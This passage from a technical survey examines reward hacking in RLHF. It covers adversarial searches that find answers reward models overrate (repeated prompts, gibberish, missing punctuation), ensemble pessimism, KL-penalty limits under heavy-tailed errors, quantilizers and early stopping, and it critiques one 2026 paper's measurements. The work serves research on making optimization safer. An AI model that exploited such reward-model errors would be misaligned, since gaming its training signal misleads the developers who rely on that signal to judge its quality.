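The large $\lambda$ makes the search favor bad answers over merely disputed ones. Suppose both reward models have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. One answer gets 3 from $R_1$ and 1 from $R_2$, and another gets 0.5 and −1. The first has the larger gap, 2 versus 1.5, but both models rate it above average, so it may well be good. With $\lambda = 10$, the first answer's total is −7 and the second's is 10.5, so the search favors the second. In a test with a gold reward, weighting the two models equally cut the search's success rate from 93 to 16 percent.

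The search also succeeded against large reward models that ranked near the top of a public leaderboard. Human annotators compared the answers the search found with ordinary ones, without knowing which method had produced each pair. The table gives the percentage of 50 pairs in which they judged the higher-reward answer to be worse. The last column is for answers from a policy trained in the usual way, but well past its best point.

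| Reward model | Example of an overrated answer | Adv-RM | Ordinary overoptimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | Repeats the prompt | 100 | 20 |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | Has gibberish in the middle of a long text | 83 | 24 |
| Nemotron, 340 billion | Lacks punctuation | 79 | 18 |

Large reward models evidently can still make gross errors, but many of these errors were not shared between models. When one Nemotron model overrated an answer, the other did not, and the answers found for the Skywork model transferred only weakly. That seems more hopeful than the 2023 findings, but it is partly a result of the search method, which looks for answers that a second reward model scores low. The search therefore excludes errors that both models share, so it provides little evidence of how common they are.

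The experiment also clarifies when disagreement is informative. On ordinary answers, disagreement had a correlation of only −0.05 with the gold reward, so penalizing it would mostly have added noise. On answers from the search, the correlation was −0.70. $R_1$ scored the two groups similarly, so strong disagreement in the second group generally meant that $R_2$ had given a low score, and that low score was usually warranted. Bukharin and colleagues conclude that very high disagreement is a useful sign of a bad answer, but small differences in disagreement are not. This fits the weak correlation that Gleave and Irving found on ordinary summaries.

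To improve $R_1$, the group pairs each overrated answer with an ordinary one that $R_1$ scores above average, and labels the ordinary one as better. They keep an overrated answer only if the disagreement about it is at least 1.96 standard deviations above what is normal for the starting policy. They add about 1,000 such pairs to the original human comparisons and retrain $R_1$ from scratch. After two rounds, the search no longer found answers that $R_1$ overrated. Adding many more pairs made the results worse, perhaps because the overrated answers resemble each other.

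With reward models trained on human comparisons, policies kept improving for two to three times as many steps as with ordinary training, according to language-model judges. They also trained more stably than policies that used an ensemble's mean or its mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation. In the test with a gold reward, the best score a policy reached rose only slightly, and the main gain was that scores declined less afterwards. The procedure took 672 GPU hours, compared with 224 for ordinary training. In these tests, disagreement was more useful for finding training examples than as a penalty, but one group ran all the tests and used only one size of policy.

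The method needs no new human labels because it assumes that an answer with a high $R_1$ score and unusually strong disagreement is bad. The human ratings suggest that this assumption is usually correct for the answers the method finds now. It would be wrong about an unusual answer that is good but that only $R_1$ scores highly, and retraining would then teach $R_1$ to give that answer a low score. Retraining mainly teaches the reward model to penalize answers in the new region. This makes the model safer to optimize against, but doesn't help it distinguish good unfamiliar answers from bad ones.

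Bukharin and colleagues also acknowledge that the method misses an answer if all the reward models wrongly rate it highly. Attacks stopped succeeding after two rounds, but this therefore does not prove that $R_1$ is reliable. For instance, if $R_1$ and $R_2$ both reward lists, the search would not favor lists, and the retraining data would not correct the error.

Correcting an error like that requires someone to identify it first. *HARVE* (2026) starts from collected examples of reward hacking, including examples from law and compliance, and reports severe failures in particular categories among eight open reward models. Its remedy changes only the last step of scoring, in which a reward model multiplies its internal representation of an answer by a vector $w$. If certain directions in the representation correspond to known hacks, one can remove the part of $w$ that lies along them:

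$$w' = w - Pw$$

where $P$ projects onto those directions. Moving an answer's representation along them then no longer changes its score. This needs no disagreement and no retraining, so it could in principle reduce a shared error. But it applies only to the hacks that people have collected, and if a direction also carries information about quality, the edit removes that too.

### What Google discloses about Gemma

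Google's technical reports on Gemma, its family of open language models, show how the company's practice has changed. The first report, *Gemma* (2024), describes a single reward function trained on human comparisons with the Bradley-Terry formula, much as for Gemini, Google's main line of models. To choose training settings and limit reward hacking, Google had a more capable language model compare the trained policy's answers with those of baseline models. The report does not describe combining this model's judgments with the reward.

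Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes several reward functions, including weight-averaged reward models trained on human feedback, feedback from running code, and rewards for reaching the known answer to a math problem. The report cites Ramé and colleagues and says that Gemma 3's training used an improved version of their method, but it doesn't describe the improvement. The section on these rewards doesn't say how many reward models Google averaged, how it weighted the different rewards, or whether it lowered scores where models disagreed.

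Weight averaging approximates the mean and discards the disagreement, so it is not a pessimistic rule on its own. The other rewards don't form an ensemble in the usual sense. If a program passes its tests but gets a low score from a reward model trained on human feedback, both may be right, since the tests measure whether the code works and the reward model measures whether people like the answer. It would then be a mistake to treat their disagreement as uncertainty about one preference, because it is a conflict between two goals. Tests and known answers reduce the dependence on learned preferences, but only for tasks where someone can check the result.

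One company's reports on its open models can't establish what other developers do or show that a method works. In blind comparisons by people on the Chatbot Arena website, the largest Gemma 3 model had a preliminary rating of 1,338, while the largest Gemma 2 model had 1,220. That gap means people would choose the newer model's answer about two thirds of the time. But Google had also changed the architecture, the training data and the rest of post-training, and any of these could account for the gain. The Gemma 3 report's tests of individual changes concentrate on the architecture and on vision. To measure what the averaged reward models contributed, Google would have to compare training runs that differ only in the reward model, and have the results judged by people or by a model that doesn't share the reward models' errors.

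## What pessimism costs, and other ways to stay within the domain

A rule that lowers the scores of disputed answers will reject some good ones. Yu and colleagues state that, to avoid this, a pessimistic score must not exceed the true reward and must come close to it for good answers. A penalty on unusual answers can't meet the second condition when such an answer is good.

### Good answers that the rule rejects

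The harm from rejecting good answers is easiest to see when the penalty is very large. In *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025), training with no penalty for uncertainty performed about as well as training with an ordinary reward model. A penalty weight of 10 worked best, and at 50 the policy stopped exploring and never learned a stable strategy. These weights depend on the units of that model's scores, so they don't carry over to other models. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) notes that taking an ensemble's minimum can also lower performance by being too conservative, which is consistent with the minimum's poor results in Fu and Xue's comparison.

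*Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) suggests one way that good answers can get low scores. Its ensemble picked the preferred answer in 67 percent of test comparisons, but it may have fitted the style of its training answers too closely, and so may misjudge text that is different but still preferable. If the ensemble's score is the minimum of its members' scores, one member with that bias is enough to give such an answer a low score.

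Whether rejecting unusual answers is a mistake depends on whether anyone can check them. Suppose a familiar answer is worth 6, and one unusual answer in five is worth 10 while the others are worth 1. An unusual answer is then worth 2.8 on average, so without a check it makes sense to reject it. But suppose an expert can tell the two kinds of unusual answer apart, and a check subtracts 0.5 from the value of the result. Checking one unusual answer, and using the familiar one if the unusual one is bad, gives an average of $6 + 0.2 \times 4 - 0.5 = 6.3$, which is 0.3 more than always rejecting unusual answers.

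### When every option is disputed

When no option is familiar, a pessimistic rule still picks the one with the highest worst-case score. Suppose two reward models score option A at 8 and −6, and option B at 3 and −5. The rule compares the minimum scores and selects B, even though one model rates it as seriously harmful. If the developer adds a fallback that both models score 0, the rule selects the fallback instead. As in inverse reward design, the result depends on the fallback's score.

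Doing nothing is a reasonable fallback for a system that recommends meals but a poor one for a system steering a car or answering someone with chest pains. Asking a person works in more situations but takes people's time. If a system handles a million requests a day and refers 1 percent of them, people have to answer 10,000 questions a day. Where the preference is undefined, in Armstrong's sense, their answers also won't reveal an existing preference.

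Developers can instead have experts label some outputs, then use those labels to correct the reward model before optimization. The choice of outputs matters a great deal. If the reward model overrates one output in 10,000, a random sample of 1,000 has a 90 percent chance of containing no overrated outputs. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) tested this approach on clinical notes and on a controlled task about sycophancy, which is telling users what they want to hear. Correcting the reward model with labels on the language model's usual outputs left the reward hacking in place, but using labels on outputs chosen by a method called envelope sampling reduced it. The paper also proves that envelope sampling needs as few labels as any other method, though only in a simplified model.

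### Can caution make reward hacking worse?

Developers often train a language model in two stages, first offline on a fixed set of comparisons, then online on a reward model's scores for the language model's new answers. *Pessimism's Paradox*, a workshop paper by Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), reports that staying close to the reference policy offline makes the online stage less safe. This is unexpected, because a language model that stays close starts the online stage nearer to the data on which the reward model is accurate.

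They trained a Qwen3 model with 14 billion parameters on a general dataset of comparisons, using direct preference optimization. They used three values of $\beta$, the coefficient that sets how strongly this method holds a policy to its reference. They then trained each resulting model online on GSM8K's math problems. The reward was the mean score of three reward models with 1.7 billion parameters each, trained on resampled versions of the same comparisons. They measured the true reward as the share of correct final answers and did not use it in training.

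To measure hacking, they divided the proxy and the true reward by their starting values and took the difference:

$$G(t) = \frac{\text{proxy}(t)}{|\text{proxy}(0)|} - \frac{\text{accuracy}(t)}{\text{accuracy}(0)}$$

The total damage is the area under this curve, counting only the times when $G$ is positive.

| Offline $\beta$ | Hacking damage | Average disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.310 | 31.1 | 1.80 |
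| 1.000 | 43.0 | 2.03 |
| 2.379 | 145.8 | 2.09 |

Sahoo and colleagues attribute the increase to the policy's lower entropy at high $\beta$, meaning that its choice of each next word is less varied. In their account, the resulting narrower range of answers falls in regions where the reward models are unreliable, so the models disagree more and online training exploits their errors faster.

The paper's measurements fit this explanation poorly. Entropy before online training was nearly the same in all three models, at about 0.81 to 0.82, and the high-$\beta$ model gained a little entropy during online training. The high-$\beta$ model's answers were also closer to the reward models' training data than the low-$\beta$ model's were, at a distance of about 0.163 compared with 0.175. The paper acknowledges this finding, but its conclusion still describes the answers as pushed out of the training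 distribution. The derivation in the appendix is meant to show that entropy falls as $\beta$ rises, but it shows the opposite. Only the increase in disagreement fits, and it is small between the two higher values of $\beta$, where the measured damage more than triples.

The measure of damage has problems too. $G$ was negative most of the time, which means that accuracy had grown more than the proxy, each relative to its starting value, although the paper interprets a negative gap as the proxy overestimating performance. In the low-$\beta$ run, $G$ fell as far as −3 million. A starting accuracy of zero could explain this. The formula adds about 0.00000012 to each denominator to avoid dividing by zero, so a later accuracy of 36 percent would count as about 3 million. If so, the biggest swings in the data come from a model that was getting better at math. The proxy term also depends on where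 the reward models' scores place zero, which is arbitrary, so a rise from 0.1 to 0.6 counts ten times as much as a rise from 1 to 1.5.

The penalty for moving away from the starting point in the online stage also scales with $\beta$, so the three runs differed online as well as offline. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of cautious offline training from that of a heavier online penalty. Sahoo and colleagues report a perfect rank correlation between $\beta$ and damage, with $p < 0.05$, but three unrelated values fall in increasing order one time in six. They derive an optimal $\beta$ of about 1.08 from a fitted curve that, they concede, passes through any three such points by construction.

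One experiment with small reward models and these weaknesses is not enough to overturn the usual advice. It also did not directly test pessimistic aggregation, because the online stage maximized the ensemble's mean. Its claim could still be true, and several runs per setting, with the same online penalty and plain accuracy figures, would test it fairly.

A reference policy that is too narrow causes a different problem. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) held a reference policy's average action fixed, at a level that achieved 60 percent of the best possible performance, and varied only the spread of its actions. As the spread shrank, the KL penalty and the training updates grew enormous, and learning slowed or failed. For two normally distributed policies with the same variance $\sigma^2$ and averages that differ by $\delta$, the divergence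 is $\delta^2/(2\sigma^2)$. A difference of 0.1 therefore gives a divergence of 0.5 at a variance of 0.01, but 5 at a variance of 0.001. The trained policy then fails to improve, which is a different failure from reward hacking.

### The KL penalty and heavy tails

Several methods restrain an optimizer without estimating where the reward is uncertain. The most common is the KL penalty. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that its protection depends on the tail of the reward error distribution, meaning how often extreme errors occur. A tail is heavy if the probability of exceeding $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential as $t$ grows. Incomes and financial returns commonly have heavy tails, while the normal distribution has a light one.

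The proof constructs a policy that behaves like the starting policy except that, with a small probability $c/t$, it gives an answer whose reward exceeds $t$. This raises the average reward by roughly $c$ or more. The cost in KL divergence is about

$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c/t}{P(\text{reward} > t)}$$

With a heavy tail, this cost goes to zero as $t$ grows. The next table sets $c = 1$ and compares a heavy tail, where the probability of exceeding $t$ is $1/t^3$, with a light one, where it is $e^{-t}$.

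| Reward threshold $t$ | How often the policy exceeds it | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 0.08 | 0.94 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.002 | 1.00 |

A policy can therefore raise its proxy reward without limit while its divergence from the starting policy approaches zero. If true quality has a light tail, such a small divergence barely changes it, so nearly all of the gain in proxy reward is error.

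If quality and error are independent and both have light tails, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises true quality without limit. This can fail without independence. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which a proxy is exact for very good and very bad outputs, but has large, normally distributed errors for outputs with a true quality between −1 and 1. The highest proxy scores belong almost entirely to outputs in that range, even though the errors average zero and have light tails.

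Kwa and colleagues also examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and found that their scores mostly looked light-tailed. A search for unusually high scores found a text that the larger model scored at 2.24, against an average of 0.33. The language model was so unlikely to write that text that producing it 1 percent of the time would require a divergence of 13.35 and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. The search covered a tiny part of all possible text, so it can't rule out worse cases. Kwa and colleagues suspect that overoptimization in the experiment by Gao and colleagues came from dependence between error and quality.

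The heavy-tail theorem also shows only that bad policies exist, and training may not find them. Capping the reward would exclude them, but a cap can misstate the goal. A stock-trading system with capped rewards would receive the same penalty for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

Taking the minimum over an ensemble can make the problem less severe. Suppose five reward models have independent errors with the heavy tail in the table. The chance that their mean error exceeds $t$ still shrinks only like $1/t^3$, but the chance that their minimum error exceeds $t$ shrinks like $1/t^{15}$. Using the minimum raises the divergence in the table's first row from 0.08 to about 0.63. The tail is still technically heavy, and the minimum doesn't help if all five models share the same error.

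The penalty also depends on the reference policy. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) considers a reference policy learned by imitating a trusted person. A Bayesian imitator that is unsure how the person would act gives some probability to strange actions, so an optimizer can choose them with little penalty. The paper proposes giving each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the person gives it. If one model predicts A 70 percent of the time and B 30 percent, and another predicts 20 and 80, the minimums are 20 and 30 percent. The imitator asks for help the remaining 50 percent of the time. This guarantees a penalty at least as strong as one based on the person's actual behavior, but people may have to keep answering requests for help, and there may be no policy that stays close to such a cautious reference.

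### Quantilizers

A quantilizer limits optimization by choosing at random among good options. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed it in work that MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes. The developer supplies a trusted distribution $D$ of actions, such as those a person might take. A $q$-quantilizer ranks the actions by their proxy reward and samples from the top fraction $q$ of $D$. It therefore makes no action more than $1/q$ times as likely as $D$ does. For any cost $c$ that is never negative,

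$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[c] = \sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,c(a) = \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{D}[c]$$

where $Q$ is the quantilizer's distribution. If one human plan in 10,000 would cause a disaster, a quantilizer that samples from the top 1 percent causes it at most once in 100 times. A maximizer would cause it every time if that plan ranked first. The developer doesn't need to know what the disaster is, and the bound holds even if every reward model overrates it.

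*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows what this guarantees about true performance. Suppose the proxy leaves out a harm that lowers the true reward of the trusted actions by $k$ on average. A quantilizer's average true reward is then at least its average proxy reward minus $k/q$. For example, let the proxy rewards of human plans follow a normal distribution with mean 5 and standard deviation 2, and let $k = 0.5$.

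| Fraction $q$ | Average proxy reward | Guaranteed true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| 0.5 | 6.6 | 5.6 |
| 0.1 | 8.5 | 3.5 |
| 0.01 | 10.3 | −39.7 |

Mild selection has the best guarantee here, but a developer who doesn't know $k$ can't tell which $q$ to use.

The guarantee also assumes that the proxy leaves out harms but not benefits. Suppose half of the human plans have a hidden benefit of 1,000 and the other half have a hidden harm of 1,000, averaging zero. If the harmful half ranks higher on the proxy, a quantilizer with $q = 0.5$ causes 1,000 in hidden harm each time. Carey proves that when hidden effects have no limit in either direction, only plain imitation has a guarantee. When hidden harm can't exceed a known limit, either imitation or full optimization has a better guarantee than quantilizing.

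Best-of-100 has the same limit on hidden costs as a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$, since neither makes any answer more than 100 times as likely. With normally distributed scores, the quantilizer's choice averages 2.67 standard deviations above the mean, compared with a slightly lower 2.51 for best-of-100. *When to use quantilization* points out that adding a bonus for likely actions to the proxy and then taking the single best action gives no such limit, because the system may always pick the same action, however high its hidden cost.

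Carey tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks, with the rewards changed so that the proxy favored the wrong behavior, such as leaning forward instead of walking. Systems trained to maximize the proxy exploited it in all three, and the quantilizers did better. A quantilizer clearly beat plain imitation in the leaning task, at $q = 0.01$, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, a hill-climbing car and a pinball game. The guarantee applied only in pinball. The quantilizers learned from recorded human play, so they only approximated the distribution that the theorem describes.

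MIRI's summary adds that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. A system that samples from the top tenth at each of ten steps can make a particular sequence up to $10^{10}$ times as likely as the trusted distribution does. A language model should therefore quantilize over whole answers rather than over each word. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the idea to sequences of decisions by placing the hidden cost in the reward for each step, and shows how to calculate the resulting policy efficiently. It also treats the trusted distribution as defining the domain in which the proxy works, so a developer has to supply that domain rather than rely on an ensemble to reveal it.

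The bound gives little protection against bad habits that are already common. For example, a quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ would allow the roughly sixfold increase in lists that Eisenstein and colleagues found.

### Early stopping

Another approach is to optimize the proxy as usual but stop before the true reward falls. Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, derive a stopping point from geometry. They describe a policy by a vector $\eta$ that records how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. The policy's average reward is then a linear function of $\eta$, so each reward function corresponds to a direction in the space of policies. If the angle between the true and proxy directions is less than 90 degrees, moving straight along the proxy's direction raises both rewards.

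An optimizer can't always move straight, because it runs into constraints, such as the fact that no probability can fall below zero. It then has to slide along the boundary, and each change of direction may turn it away from the true reward. Suppose the angle between the two rewards is at most $\theta$. Karwowski and colleagues prove that optimization should stop as soon as

$$\frac{\text{gain in proxy reward}}{\text{distance moved in } \eta} \;<\; \sin\theta \times \text{the fastest possible rate}$$

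With $\theta = 30$ degrees, this means stopping when the rate of progress falls below 50 percent of its fastest value. The threshold is 17 percent at 10 degrees and 87 percent at 60 degrees. Continuing past this point would reduce the reward under at least one reward function within the angle $\theta$. If the rate of progress declines steadily, stopping there gives the highest worst-case reward on the path.

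The group tested this in small simulated environments, such as grids and random networks of up to 512 situations. Without early stopping, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of about 30,000 cases. Early stopping prevented every such fall but lost between 10 and 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the environment. Most reward functions within the angle would have kept rising, so stopping to guard against the worst one usually loses some true reward.

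The experimenters knew $\theta$ because they had constructed the true rewards. A developer has to estimate it, perhaps from expert judgments. An estimate that is too high only makes the rule stop early, but one that is too low can lead to as much damage as having no rule. Karwowski and colleagues also suggest using the stopping point as a signal to collect more information about the true reward.

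*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) develops the counterpart for best-of-$n$, where the developer limits the search instead of the training. It describes four possible patterns as the search gets stronger, and the proxy score rises in all of them. The true reward can keep rising, rise and then fall, fall throughout, or fall at first and rise later. In the last case, a developer who stops at the first decline would stop too early.

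### Combining these methods with an ensemble

All three methods can use an ensemble's pessimistic score as the proxy, but each still needs information that the ensemble doesn't supply.

| Method | What the developer must know | What an ensemble can add |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | How heavy the tail of the reward error is, and whether error depends on quality | A score with fewer extreme errors |
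| Quantilizer | A trusted distribution, and how much hidden harm it contains | A better ranking of the trusted actions |
| Early stopping | An upper limit on the angle between proxy and true reward | A rough estimate of that angle |

Combining an ensemble with a KL penalty let Coste and colleagues use a much weaker penalty. The case for combining an ensemble with a quantilizer is theoretical, but the two methods cover different failures. The ensemble can lower the rank of answers that only some members overrate. If all the members overrate an answer that the trusted distribution produces once in 100,000 samples, a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ still produces it at most once in 1,000.

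Early stopping depends more on the members' errors being independent. Suppose each of two reward models is 30 degrees away from the true reward. If their errors point in unrelated directions, the angle between the models is about 41 degrees, and a developer can calculate the 30 degrees from that. If they make the same error, the angle between them is zero, and the developer would conclude that the proxy is safe to optimize without limit.
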